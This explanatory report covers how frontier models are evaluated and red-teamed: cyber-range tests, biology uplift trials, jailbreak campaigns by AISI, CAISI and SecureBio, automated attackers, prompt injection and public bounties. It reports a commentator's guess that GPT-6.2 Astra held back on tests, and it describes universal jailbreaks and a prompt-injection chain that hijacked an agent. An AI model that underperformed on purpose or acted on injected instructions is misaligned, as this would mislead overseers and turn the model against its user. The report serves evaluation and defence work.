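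On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the cybersecurity test in all 12 runs, though 12 is still a small sample. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an infrastructure fault ended one more. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* takes the time in its headline from the fastest run, which cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

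Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run also used 73.1 million tokens. With a cap of 50 million tokens, at least half of the 12 runs would have ended before the model succeeded. With the 2.5 million cap that AISI once used for narrower tasks, probably none would have succeeded, and AISI might have reported that its prediction was holding up.

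AISI misconfigured a router when setting up the range, which let the models reach internal systems from their starting machine without first breaking into the outward-facing computers, though they still had no passwords. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's description of this as "a position of assumed compromise". Zero Energy is therefore evidence about what these models can do once they are inside a network, but not about whether they could have got in. AISI plans to correct the error and test both starting positions.

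The range was easier than a well-run company's network in other ways. It had automated protection on its machines, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them. AISI had turned off one of Windows' defences because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The models ran without the protections that OpenAI puts on its public versions, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same results.

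AISI nevertheless warned that the results are a minimum. It said the models' abilities "likely exceed what we have shared", and that better supporting software, larger budgets or a human guide could all improve their performance. This is compatible with the list of weaknesses, because the results are a minimum for what the models can do under these conditions, not for how often they would succeed against a company with a competent security team.

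AISI tested a pre-release version between 10 and 13 November, according to Diario TI, and OpenAI released the model on the 17th. By then OpenAI had placed it at the Critical level for cybersecurity, so the result couldn't have moved it to a higher category. The result could still have affected how much OpenAI relied on its safeguards.

A failure on a range can be just as hard to interpret. Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, a range that AISI built around industrial control equipment. But AISI pointed out that the model got stuck in the office part of the network, so the test revealed little about its skill with industrial systems.

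Irregular, a security company, uses real software and hardware for some of its tests. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved an Elite challenge, so the test can still measure improvement. Oddly, both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. The labels may describe what people find hard, in which case it is less reassuring to learn that a model fails only on difficult tasks.

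### Expert judgement of open-ended answers

A test with an answer key can't measure some dangers, because nobody can write a marking scheme in advance for a new idea. Specialists instead talk to the model freely and judge its responses. Virologists at SecureBio do this alongside the organization's standard tests.

OpenAI tried a stricter version for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to its account quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). Two leading experts in pandemic science used a railfree model to look for non-public, sensitive information about existing and new biological threats. OpenAI told them to use minimal, open-ended prompts, as an adversary without specialised knowledge might at an early stage. They worked in a secure environment and did not share details outside the testing group. They concluded that the model struggled to combine known concepts into creative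 or novel threats.

People with this background can recognise a dangerous idea that a novice or an automated grader would miss, but there were only two of them. If one specialist in five would notice what makes a particular answer dangerous, a panel of two would miss it 64% of the time and a panel of ten about 11% of the time, provided the members judge independently. A larger panel helps less if its members all trained in the same laboratory. A company also can't simply invite 50 people, because everyone who takes part may learn something that should not spread.

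When experts disagree, a company should have each of them record their reasons separately rather than average their scores. If one grader calls an answer useless and another calls it dangerous, the average is "somewhat helpful", which neither believes. Someone can use the recorded reasons to check whether one grader has practical experience that the other lacks, or whether they are answering different questions, such as whether the answer is correct and whether it is new. A safe experiment can sometimes settle the disagreement. If it can't, the decision-makers should see both opinions.

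OpenAI had good reason not to publish what the two experts found, but this also means that outsiders have a verdict without the evidence behind it. A second panel with the same access could at least show whether other experts reach the same conclusion.

### Controlled uplift trials

Only a trial with people can measure uplift directly. The testers assign participants at random to work with or without the model, then compare how many in each group complete the task. A biology trial requires a laboratory, safe substitutes for the dangerous work, and months of preparation.

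Hong and colleagues published such a trial in February 2026, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 novices tasks in a physical laboratory that together modelled a virology workflow. One group could use the AI models of the time, and the other had only the internet. The researchers registered their plan in advance and assessed the results blind.

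The trial's primary endpoint, the main outcome chosen in advance, was completion of the workflow. In the group with AI, 5.2% of participants completed it, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, or about four people compared with five. Two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order, so the figures don't suggest that the models reduced anyone's chances. They do count against a very large benefit, because a trial of this size would have shown a rise in the completion rate to 40%.

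Participants who had AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. The most notable gap was in growing cells, where about 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. After seeing the data, the researchers combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI lowering the success rate by a quarter and also with AI multiplying it by more than two and a half. This estimate deserves less weight than the primary endpoint, because researchers who choose an analysis after seeing the data have more freedom to find an effect, but it is still a reason not to summarise the trial as "AI doesn't help".

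The trial shows that a high test score doesn't necessarily mean a model will help people cause harm. By the spring of 2025, models had scored about twice as high as experts on the VCT, yet novices with access to AI that summer didn't finish the laboratory work more often than novices without it. Besides knowing what to do, people need steady hands, materials and time, and they have to recognise good advice. OpenAI's 2025 post also describes physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a barrier, though not an absolute one.

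These results don't settle the question for the models of late 2026, which have more knowledge and can complete long tasks that the models in the trial could not. Users have also had another year to learn how to work with them. Participants with some biological training, or with more time, might have gained more than these novices did. But higher test scores don't prove that a new trial would turn out differently, because the models in this trial also scored high and gave participants no clear benefit. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published.

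A developer can't realistically wait for a trial before every release. This one took place in the summer, and by the time it was published the following February, newer models had replaced those it tested. Trials are more useful for interpreting quicker tests such as the VCT. If several trials over successive generations of models showed how novices' results change as VCT scores rise, a developer could infer something from the next model's score, but so far it has only one such result.

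### Four biology assessments of GPT-6.2 Astra

The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra contains several assessments of its biological capabilities, and they don't agree. thezvi sets them side by side.

| Who assessed the model | What it had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tests for the High and Critical thresholds | Slightly worse on the High tests, slightly better on the Critical ones |
| Sequitur Research | Plan and carry out weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms, without guidance | Large improvement |
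| SecureBio | Answer specialist questions, rebuild biological software and complete other long tasks | Better in some areas and worse in others |
| Two pandemic scientists | Produce ideas for threats in response to minimal prompts | Weak |

The middle column explains much of the difference between the teams' findings, so more than one team may be right. A person can be an excellent laboratory technician without having original ideas, and the same may be true of a model. Results differed even within SecureBio's own tests, where GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than its predecessor on virology and human pathogens but lower on molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set of tests.

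Differences in effort may explain part of the rest. Sequitur's model had a simulated facility with many resources and a job that would take weeks in a real laboratory, while the pandemic scientists were told to keep their prompts minimal. If newer models gain more from generous conditions, as they do in cybersecurity, Sequitur's test would show more improvement than a short conversation would. The scientists' instructions were suitable for testing what a poorly informed adversary would get, but not for finding the worst that the model could produce.

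Differences between the model versions tested are a less convincing explanation. The four variants SecureBio tested on the VCT had different safeguards, but all scored between about 59% and 62%. SecureBio did find a problem with refusals in an early variant, which OpenAI corrected before launch. The pandemic scientists used a railfree model, so refusals can't easily explain their verdict either.

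thezvi's own guess is that the model sensed it was under test and held back, whether or not this was a deliberate choice. Some of the evidence fits. Sequitur's organisms were harmless, and a model that held back only on dangerous-looking work would do well with them. It would also do well on ordinary science, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims a gain of nine percentage points over GPT-6 Astra on one scientific benchmark. But SecureBio's results point the other way. The model improved on the virology and pathogen questions, which look the most dangerous, and did worse on molecular biology, which looks fairly innocent. The drop of three points on a task about evading the screening of DNA orders fits the theory better, but it is small. Holding back remains possible, though nothing in these scores requires it.

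Sequitur's simulation may also make the model look more capable than it is. Its designers decided what could go wrong, and they assumed an advanced facility that most people could not get into. Given the trial by Hong and colleagues, success on such a task does not prove that a novice could do the real work.

The disagreement made little difference to the release, because OpenAI had already placed the model at High for biology. It matters more for judging how close the next model is to Critical, a level OpenAI says it is beginning to prepare for. The most worrying result came from Sequitur, but OpenAI says that test does not yet have an indicative threshold for concerning uplift, so no improvement, however large, could trigger a consequence OpenAI had fixed in advance.

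OpenAI could test the explanation about effort fairly cheaply. It could invite the two scientists back, pair them with people skilled at getting the most out of a model, and give them a larger budget and no limit on their prompts. A separate panel could then grade the ideas blind, mixed with ideas from human specialists and from GPT-6 Astra. If the new model still did badly, OpenAI would have much stronger evidence that it is weak at inventing threats.

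## Have experts attack the safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra after classifying it as High for biology and Critical for cybersecurity, so the case for the release rested on the model's safeguards. A company in that position needs to know how hard its safeguards are to get past.

A capability test of the AI tutor ends once the teachers have a good essay from it. A safeguard test assumes the tutor can write one and measures how hard it is for a pupil to get it from the protected version. The pupil may need time, skill or money, may have several accounts banned, and may still end up with a worse essay than the unprotected version would write.

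Asking only whether anyone can break the safeguards isn't very useful, because so far someone always has. Davies (2025), one of AISI's specialists, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the specialists had broken every model they tried to test, but that some took them minutes and others took hours.

The first attacker also has to do more work than everyone who follows. One pupil may need a week to work out how to get essays from the tutor, but the whole school can then copy the method in a minute. To stop the copying, the company has to notice the method, block it and ban the accounts that use it. A red team should therefore report both how long it took to find its method and how easily an unskilled person could repeat it.

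Real safeguards come in layers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes several layers for hacking requests. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity and passes them to a slower model, which blocks the most dangerous answers. Accounts that set off enough warnings go to automated and sometimes human review, and OpenAI can restrict or ban them. Someone who gets one harmful answer past the filters therefore still has to avoid detection long enough to finish an attack.

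### Attack, report, repair, retest

Before the first attack, the developer writes down a set of forbidden requests and a standard for what counts as a harmful answer. The attackers look for one method that works on the whole set. They log their hours and, if the developer shares the data, the warnings they set off.

They have to report the exact version and configuration they tested, the full transcripts, and how many of the requests the method worked on. They send the report to the developer privately, because it is also a set of instructions for misusing the model. Security researchers have long reported software flaws to the maker before publishing them, and in September 2025 AISI published work with the National Cyber Security Centre on adapting this practice to AI safeguards.

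The developer then either blocks the reported method, which is quicker, or fixes the weakness behind it.

The retest starts with the old attacks, which engineers call regression testing. OpenAI said it did this for GPT-6 Astra with all the jailbreaks from its earlier testing periods. New attackers then try the repaired version, as the tutor's release rule requires. Someone should also check harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would pass the other two checks. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that, on one set of biology prompts, the model refused 66% of the high-risk ones and answered 99% of the safe ones. The best models refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts. If a repair raised GPT-5.6 Sol's figure to 100% but also made it refuse half the safe questions, customers would probably complain too much for OpenAI to keep the repair.

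### How much to tell the attackers

A company can give the experts an ordinary account and no information about the safeguards, or it can explain how the safeguards work and let the experts switch parts of them off. Testing with an ordinary account gives a better estimate of how hard an attack would be for a real outsider. Inside knowledge and access help a small team find more weaknesses in the few weeks it has, which partly makes up for real attackers being more numerous and able to keep trying for months after launch.

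OpenAI took the second approach. AISI began attacking its safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and the August release of GPT-5. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists the access it gave AISI. The second column below explains what each item is good for.

| What OpenAI provided | What testers can do with it |
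|---|---|
| Unreleased prototypes of the safeguards | Report weaknesses before customers depend on those safeguards |
| Helpful-only versions of the models | Attack the filters without first having to get past the model's refusals |
| OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse | Know which answers OpenAI wants to block |
| The written reasoning of the monitoring models | See why a monitor let something through |
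| Some protections switched off on request | Attack one layer at a time |
| Account bans switched off | Carry on after failures that would have cost a real attacker the account |

The teams met about once a week. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again, sometimes against a configuration OpenAI had built to follow up an earlier finding. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI made engineering fixes to its products, corrected how it enforced its policies, and retrained some classifiers. It also used a set of AISI's universal jailbreaks to measure whether its monitors were improving.

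Testing the whole product was especially useful because AISI found configuration faults that let harmful inputs or outputs through without moderation. A team that tested only the classifier could have judged it excellent without learning that some conversations didn't reach it.

AISI's attackers could find attacks that real attackers would struggle to find, and the clearest reason is that AISI's were exempt from account bans. Suppose it takes 300 failed attempts to work out an attack on the tutor, and the company suspends an account after ten. A tester with suspensions switched off can keep trying on one account, but a pupil would need about 30 accounts and would have to open them without the company connecting them.

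According to OpenAI, AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger by the end. Finding a universal attack on the full system then took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so AISI expected that monitoring would probably flag a malicious user who tried this and eventually lead to a ban. This prediction is reasonable, but AISI couldn't test it with the bans switched off. A second group with ordinary accounts and no inside information could test it. The prediction also covers only people who develop an attack themselves. Someone who gets a finished method from others sets off far fewer warnings, because the failed attempts happened on other people's accounts.

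Most of the details come from OpenAI, which had an interest in reporting a good outcome. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both OpenAI and Anthropic gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards, and that this helped. In its review of 2025, AISI counted dozens of vulnerabilities from its biosecurity work with the two companies. There is therefore good evidence that the flaws existed and that AISI had this access, but the public learned the verdict on the repaired system's strength from OpenAI, which built it.

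### CAISI and ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked with OpenAI to look for ways an outsider could turn ChatGPT Agent against the person using it. This was a different danger from the one AISI had been investigating, which was a malicious user getting help from a model.

It found two new security flaws and at first thought that other protections in the product made them useless to an attacker. Further work showed that the flaws were dangerous when combined with a weakness specific to AI agents. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

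A 50% success rate is high for an attack like this, since a criminal can try it on many people and needs only some attempts to work. Red-team managers can also learn from CAISI's mistaken first assessment, because nobody would have tried the two flaws together if the team had closed them as harmless. CAISI's testers combined expertise in ordinary computer security and in AI agents, and each flaw probably looked less serious to someone with expertise in only one of them.

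The speed of the repair is little help in judging the decision to release the product. CAISI used its early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system was built, but it later red-teamed the released version, so customers were already using a product with these flaws. Readers of a system card that mentions "early access" for a government tester can easily assume that the tester finished before launch, so decision-makers should ask for the date of each attack.

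*CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), published by the US standards agency NIST, confirms that CAISI's work with the two companies led to concrete security improvements, but gives no success rate or repair time.

### GPT-5.5: six hours and an unverified repair

AISI also attacked the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5 before OpenAI released it in April 2026. OpenAI had classed the model as High for cybersecurity, so it needed effective safeguards. AISI found a universal jailbreak that got forbidden answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model acted over many steps. The jailbreak took six hours of expert work to develop.

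OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. AISI was supposed to check the result, but the version it received had a configuration problem, so it could not verify whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI reported this in the system card and released the model.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the configuration problem was in the deployed version, but according to the system card it was in the version provided to AISI. A fault in the deployed version would mean that customers had a misconfigured product, whereas a fault in AISI's version leaves the repair unproven. The system card is closer to the events, and its wording supports only a fault in AISI's version.

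OpenAI had some other evidence that its safeguards worked, because other outside experts had also attacked them and the final launch configuration blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that OpenAI had verified from those campaigns. This shows that OpenAI could fix the jailbreaks people reported. But AISI had already succeeded in six hours, so the main thing to find out was how long it would have needed to find a new jailbreak, and this evidence doesn't show that.

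OpenAI had reasons to launch anyway. It could ban accounts and update its filters after release, and GPT-5.5 fell short of the Critical threshold. According to the card, the model broke into a simulated company network in one of ten attempts in AISI's tests, and that network had no active defences. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. But giving AISI a working copy and a few more days to test it would have taken little effort compared with the value of the results. Under a rule like the tutor company's, OpenAI would have had to delay the launch until new attackers had failed.

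The failure was ordinary and partly avoidable. Before experts start work on a test copy, the developer can send it a few dozen requests that the launch version is known to block and check that the copy blocks them too. The developer should also allow time to deliver a second copy in case the first is broken.

Until someone has attacked the final version, decision-makers should record the finding as "broken in six hours, repair unverified", not "found and fixed".

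### GPT-6.2 Astra: a repair that outsiders did check

SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra went better, and SecureBio published the dates.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI could know by then |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 26 October | SecureBio received access | Nothing yet from SecureBio |
| Friday 30 October | It delivered preliminary findings | One safeguard layer had almost stopped working on one test |
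| Friday 6 November | It received updated launch candidates | A repair existed, but SecureBio had not tested it |
| Friday 13 November | It delivered its final report | The repair worked on the same test |
| Tuesday 17 November | OpenAI released the model | |

SecureBio tested several variants of the same underlying model with different safeguards. Some had the full production protections. One had the biological classifiers switched off but kept the model's trained refusals, and one had neither.

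The important result came from a test of whether a model will help someone get around the checks that DNA companies run on customers' orders. With the classifiers off, the first variant refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. In some cases it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio pointed out that a user could still apply that help to something harmful.

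After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request with the classifiers off. The variants with full production safeguards had already refused every request, because the classifiers blocked them.

Testing only the launch configuration would have produced a perfect score both before and after the repair. It would not have shown that nearly all of the protection on this task came from one layer, the classifiers. Users can bypass the classifiers with a jailbreak, and OpenAI can turn them off for trusted customers.

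The timing was good in one respect and tight in another. SecureBio delivered its most important finding after four days, which left OpenAI a week for the repair and SecureBio another week to check it. If it had saved everything for the final report, OpenAI would have learned of the problem with one working day left before the launch. (Testers on other releases have had more time or less, and that affects how far to trust their results.)

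The retest has limits, though, because SecureBio ran the same test before and after the repair, and refusing a plainly worded request is much easier than resisting a determined attacker. OpenAI may have restored the model's general caution or only its caution about DNA orders, and either could produce a score of 100%. Testing the repaired variant with new biology requests on neighbouring subjects, and then trying to jailbreak it, would help to show which. In its assessment of GPT-5.5, SecureBio had said that it did not systematically test resistance to jailbreaks and so could not say whether the safeguards would stop a highly motivated user.

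### Hours to a universal jailbreak

The most common measure of the effort an attack takes is the time an expert team needs to find a universal jailbreak. It is easy to understand, and a release rule can include it ("no universal jailbreak within 40 hours"). Davies, whose team uses it, calls it "a pretty rough metric".

| What AISI attacked | Time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| An earlier model (figures from a talk published in December 2025) | About 10 minutes |
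| A model released six months after it | More than 7 hours |
| One model, on biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same model, on other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| The latest models of different companies | From about 30 minutes to about 5 hours |
| GPT-5.5, on cyber misuse (April 2026) | 6 hours |

The increase from ten minutes to seven hours is roughly fortyfold and probably reflects real progress. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* reports that AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report also found rising times, along with differences between companies. But the two figures measure somewhat different activities. AISI broke the earlier model with a public method it already knew, so the ten minutes were mostly spent applying that method, while the seven hours included inventing a new one.

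The six-hour result for GPT-5.5 can't show that safeguards had become slightly worse since the seven-hour result, because Davies didn't name the models in his comparison and companies protect some subjects far more heavily than others. In the table, changing only the subject makes a thirtyfold difference, and the choice of company makes a tenfold one. A number of hours is therefore close to meaningless without the subject. People can post shocking transcripts on the day a company publishes strong results because the transcripts usually concern subjects on which the company spent less effort.

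The time it takes to break safeguards also depends on the team. AISI's attackers do this every day and keep what they learn. Davies said that whenever the defenders made progress, his team also developed more sophisticated attacks. If the same safeguards took seven hours to break in 2025 and three in 2026, the attackers would have improved. To compare two models, a company should have the same team attack both in the same month, even though one is old. It should also state what the team knew about the safeguards, whether account bans were on, and whether "six hours" means one person for six hours or six people for one.

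How long one team takes to break the safeguards also depends partly on luck. Suppose three equally good teams would need 2, 6 and 20 hours. A company that hires one of them might get any of those numbers, but after launch attackers like all three will be trying, and the safeguards will last only as long as the fastest needs. Hiring two or three independent teams gives a much better idea of how much the times vary. If a team runs out of time after 40 hours, the result is "more than 40 hours", which doesn't mean the safeguards are secure.

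OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of biological safeguard testing in three other campaigns for its mid-2025 products. Decision-makers can't tell from that total how soon anybody succeeded.

The number of hours experts need to break a safeguard has to be judged against the attackers the company is worried about. Six hours of expert work will deter a bored teenager, who doesn't have the skills anyway, but not a group that has spent months planning an attack. For that group, the risk of detection and the speed of repairs matter more than the hours. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with industry partners on a common rating system for jailbreaks, which could be more useful than hours if it combines these factors.

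Companies also can't count on models becoming more resistant to attack as they get smarter. Davies showed data from a competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, in which models' scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance. He attributed most of the progress to deliberate investment in classifiers and training.

### Automated attackers

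Developers increasingly use AI models to attack other AI models. An automated attacker can make thousands of attempts overnight and repeat them on every new version, which would be impractical for a human team. OpenAI found universal jailbreaks through automated red-teaming while preparing GPT-5.6 and used them to improve its classifiers.

Automation also makes it practical to measure what happens when an attacker keeps trying. If attempts are independent, a model that resists 99% of them has only a 37% chance of resisting 100 in a row. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports one test of this kind, in which the model succeeds at a given number of attempts only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessors.

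Jailbreak tests can overstate how much a new model improves on older ones, however. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the system card, the fixed set of jailbreak prompts came from automated attackers that OpenAI had instructed to beat GPT models, so OpenAI expects earlier GPT models to score low. A new model will do better on prompts that beat its predecessor even if people could find just as many that beat the new model. The tests also leave out the production classifiers, so they measure the model's own refusals rather than the safeguards a customer would face.

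A developer that uses the same kind of attacker for training and testing also risks the model learning that attacker's habits. OpenAI tries to check for this by testing with attackers it doesn't use in training. These attackers produced half of the prompts in the fixed jailbreak set, and GPT-6 Astra still refused most attacks.

The card's results on prompt injection suggest that the problem is real. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, to try to turn it against its user. OpenAI used an automated attacker called GPT-Red both to train GPT-6 Astra and to test it. The failure rate in that test fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra, a factor of about 18. When Gray Swan tested both models on 1,810 attacks selected from its own arena, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, a factor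 of about three.

The tests differ in their attacks and in how they count failures, so the two factors aren't strictly comparable. But both show a large improvement, and the larger improvement was against the attacker OpenAI had used in training. A decision-maker who saw only OpenAI's figure of 99.79% might think the problem had almost disappeared. Gray Swan's attacks also came from competitions held before GPT-6 Astra was released, and someone who adapted an attack to the new model might do better than 8.5%.

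Automated attackers are good at searching a space that somebody has defined for them. They are less likely to find that a conversation can bypass moderation altogether, as AISI did in 2025, or to re-examine two flaws that had looked harmless, as CAISI did. They also need an automated judge to decide which attacks succeeded, and a judge that can't distinguish a working protocol from nonsense will count both as successes. Human experts and automated tools can be used together. AISI found its 2025 jailbreaks through both manual and automated work, and CAISI used ChatGPT Agent to help find that system's own flaws.

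A sensible arrangement is for people to look for new kinds of weakness, software to try thousands of variations on each one, and specialists to read a sample of the model's answers. Outsiders whom the company didn't choose may think of attacks that the others missed, which is one argument for public bounties.

Automation will also make hours a worse measure. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An expert may spend one hour setting up such a search and then leave it running for a week. The report would have to give the computing cost, the number of attempts and the number of warnings they set off, because the safeguards would look too weak if it gave only the hour, or too strong if it gave only the week.

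## Open the test to the public

AISI and SecureBio could work on unreleased models because OpenAI had agreed terms with a few people it trusted. OpenAI can't do the same with thousands of strangers, some of whom might misuse the model or publish what they got from it. Most public tests therefore use a substitute for the unreleased model.

| What the public attacks | Example | What the developer can learn about a new model | What it still doesn't know |
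|---|---|---|---|
| New safeguards around an older model | Anthropic's tests of 2024 and 2025 | Weaknesses in safeguards that the new model will share | How well the new model itself refuses, and how dangerous its answers would be |
| An unreleased model under a code name | The agent challenge of 2025 | How that version fails | Whether later changes removed those failures or added others |
| A model already on sale | OpenAI's biology bounties | Attacks to try on the next model | Which new attacks would work on it |
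| An app with a harmless task | The US government's pilot of 2024 | How people get round an app's rules | Whether the same approaches would work on dangerous requests |

Successful attacks on an old model are better evidence about a new one than failed attacks are. Suppose the tutor company puts its new essay filter in front of last year's tutor and invites every pupil in the country to attack it. If a pupil gets an essay past the filter, the company should expect the same trick to work on the new tutor until it has tested it there. If nobody does, the company has learned less, because the new tutor may write in ways that the filter doesn't recognise.

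*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) tested whether competition attacks that had worked on one model also worked on others. Models from the same company tended to share weaknesses, and the attacks also broke two models that hadn't been in the competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. But OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini differed substantially in how well they resisted attack, despite having similar capabilities. A developer therefore can't assume that a new model is as hard to break as the last one.

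### Anthropic's invited bounty and open demo

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two tests of classifiers trained from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. Both tests used versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model Anthropic had already released.

| | Invited bounty | Open demo, 3–10 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Effort | Over 3,000 hours (estimated) in two months | About 3,700 hours and over 300,000 chats in a week |
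| Task | Ten forbidden questions | Eight questions about chemical weapons |
| Safeguards | A prototype that refused too many harmless requests and cost a lot to run | A later demonstration system |
| Prizes | Up to $15,000 | $10,000 for the first to pass all eight questions, $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Four passed all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak |

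Too much else changed between the tests to conclude that an open crowd had beaten a selected one. Anthropic had admitted that the prototype might not be practical to deploy. It had since built a version that raised refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38% and computing costs by 23.7%, and the demo appears to have used something close to this. A filter that blocks less is usually easier to get past. The demo also had fewer questions, and an automated grader told participants whether an answer counted.

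Even the number of participants is uncertain. Anthropic says 339 people tried, but a chart caption gives 339 as the number who passed the first question, so the count may leave out people who didn't pass it.

The demo also shows how much a null result can depend on when the test ends. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, and all four winners finished on the sixth or seventh. If Anthropic had closed the demo after five days, it could have truthfully announced that hundreds of people had failed.

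Anthropic argues that the demo was easier than a real attack in two ways. A real attacker has no grader, and would have to test a recipe by following it. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate suspicious accounts and update the filters. Both points are fair, but a real attacker has more than a week.

In the spring of 2025 Anthropic ran another bounty, on filters it had not yet deployed. It gave invited participants early access to the filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and offered up to $25,000 (Anthropic, 2025). The bounty closed on 18 May, and four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a new programme on Claude Opus 4. This is a sensible way to involve outsiders before a release, since only the filters are new. However, those outsiders don't test the filters on the model being released. Anthropic's announcement gives no results.

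### A month of attacks on 22 models

Gray Swan and AISI avoided using a substitute by hiding the models' names. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, they let the public attack AI agents known only by code names such as Polaris and Vega. Several ran on unreleased models. The agents had simulated tools, and participants tried to get them to do 44 forbidden things, such as disclosing another patient's medical records.

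According to Gray Swan (2025), participants made 1.8 million attempts and succeeded about 62,000 times. They broke all 22 models on each of the 44 behaviours.

The comparisons between models were more informative. Attacks succeeded more than four times as often per chat against the weakest model as against the strongest. In the researchers' analysis, prompt injections succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat. A developer with limited time before launch could use that result to decide which defence to work on.

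The largest recent event came too late to inform most of the releases described here. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that 4,508 people took part in a challenge from 16 to 27 November 2026, sending 5.7 million messages and recording 157,308 successes. Readers can't use the totals to judge whether models have improved since 2025, because Gray Swan counted whole chats as attempts then and single messages this time.

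### Spoilers, stereotypes and a model card

Some public exercises test harmless tasks, which lets the organisers admit almost anyone. In autumn 2024, NIST ran a pilot called ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI). Any adult living in the United States could enrol, and 457 people did (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*). They tried to make one app reveal the plots of television series, another suggest food that broke a user's dietary rules, and a third give false travel information.

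NIST (2025) told participants that spoilers stood in for privileged content, including personal data and dangerous information. A spoiler test can show whether an app withholds information when users try hard to extract it. But developers protect information about weapons far more heavily than television plots, so the test can't show whether a model would provide dangerous instructions.

The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) covers the first challenge run by Singapore's regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which looked for cultural stereotypes. In November 2024, 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology tested four models in person, followed by 308 people online in December. Participants were asked to behave like ordinary users, not attackers. In the in-person event, graders confirmed bias in 49.2% of the English answers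 that participants had flagged, and in 67.2% of those in Asian languages.

IMDA cautions that participants' language skills affected these figures. Differences between graders probably did too. Still, a developer that had tested only in English would have missed most of the problems these participants found.

For its 2026 challenge, IMDA invited more than 80 participants from 14 countries to extract protected data from apps. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes one participant who needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques to succeed in English, but succeeded at the first attempt in Khmer. This is a single case, but according to GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, the full report also found the apps weaker in regional languages than in English.

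At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, participants mostly looked for individual failures. In 2024 the organisers gave participants an open model called OLMo and its model card, the document describing what the model could do and how often it should refuse. Participants had to show that the model failed more often than the card described, or in a way it didn't mention, because a single bad answer didn't prove the card wrong if the card already allowed for a few.

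A researcher at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, won the prize for the best single submission. The entry showed that OLMo would readily give legal advice and summarise laws that didn't exist. The organisers added a warning about professional advice to the model card. The developer had documented the model without considering this use, the kind of omission an outsider is well placed to notice.

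### Bounties for biological jailbreaks

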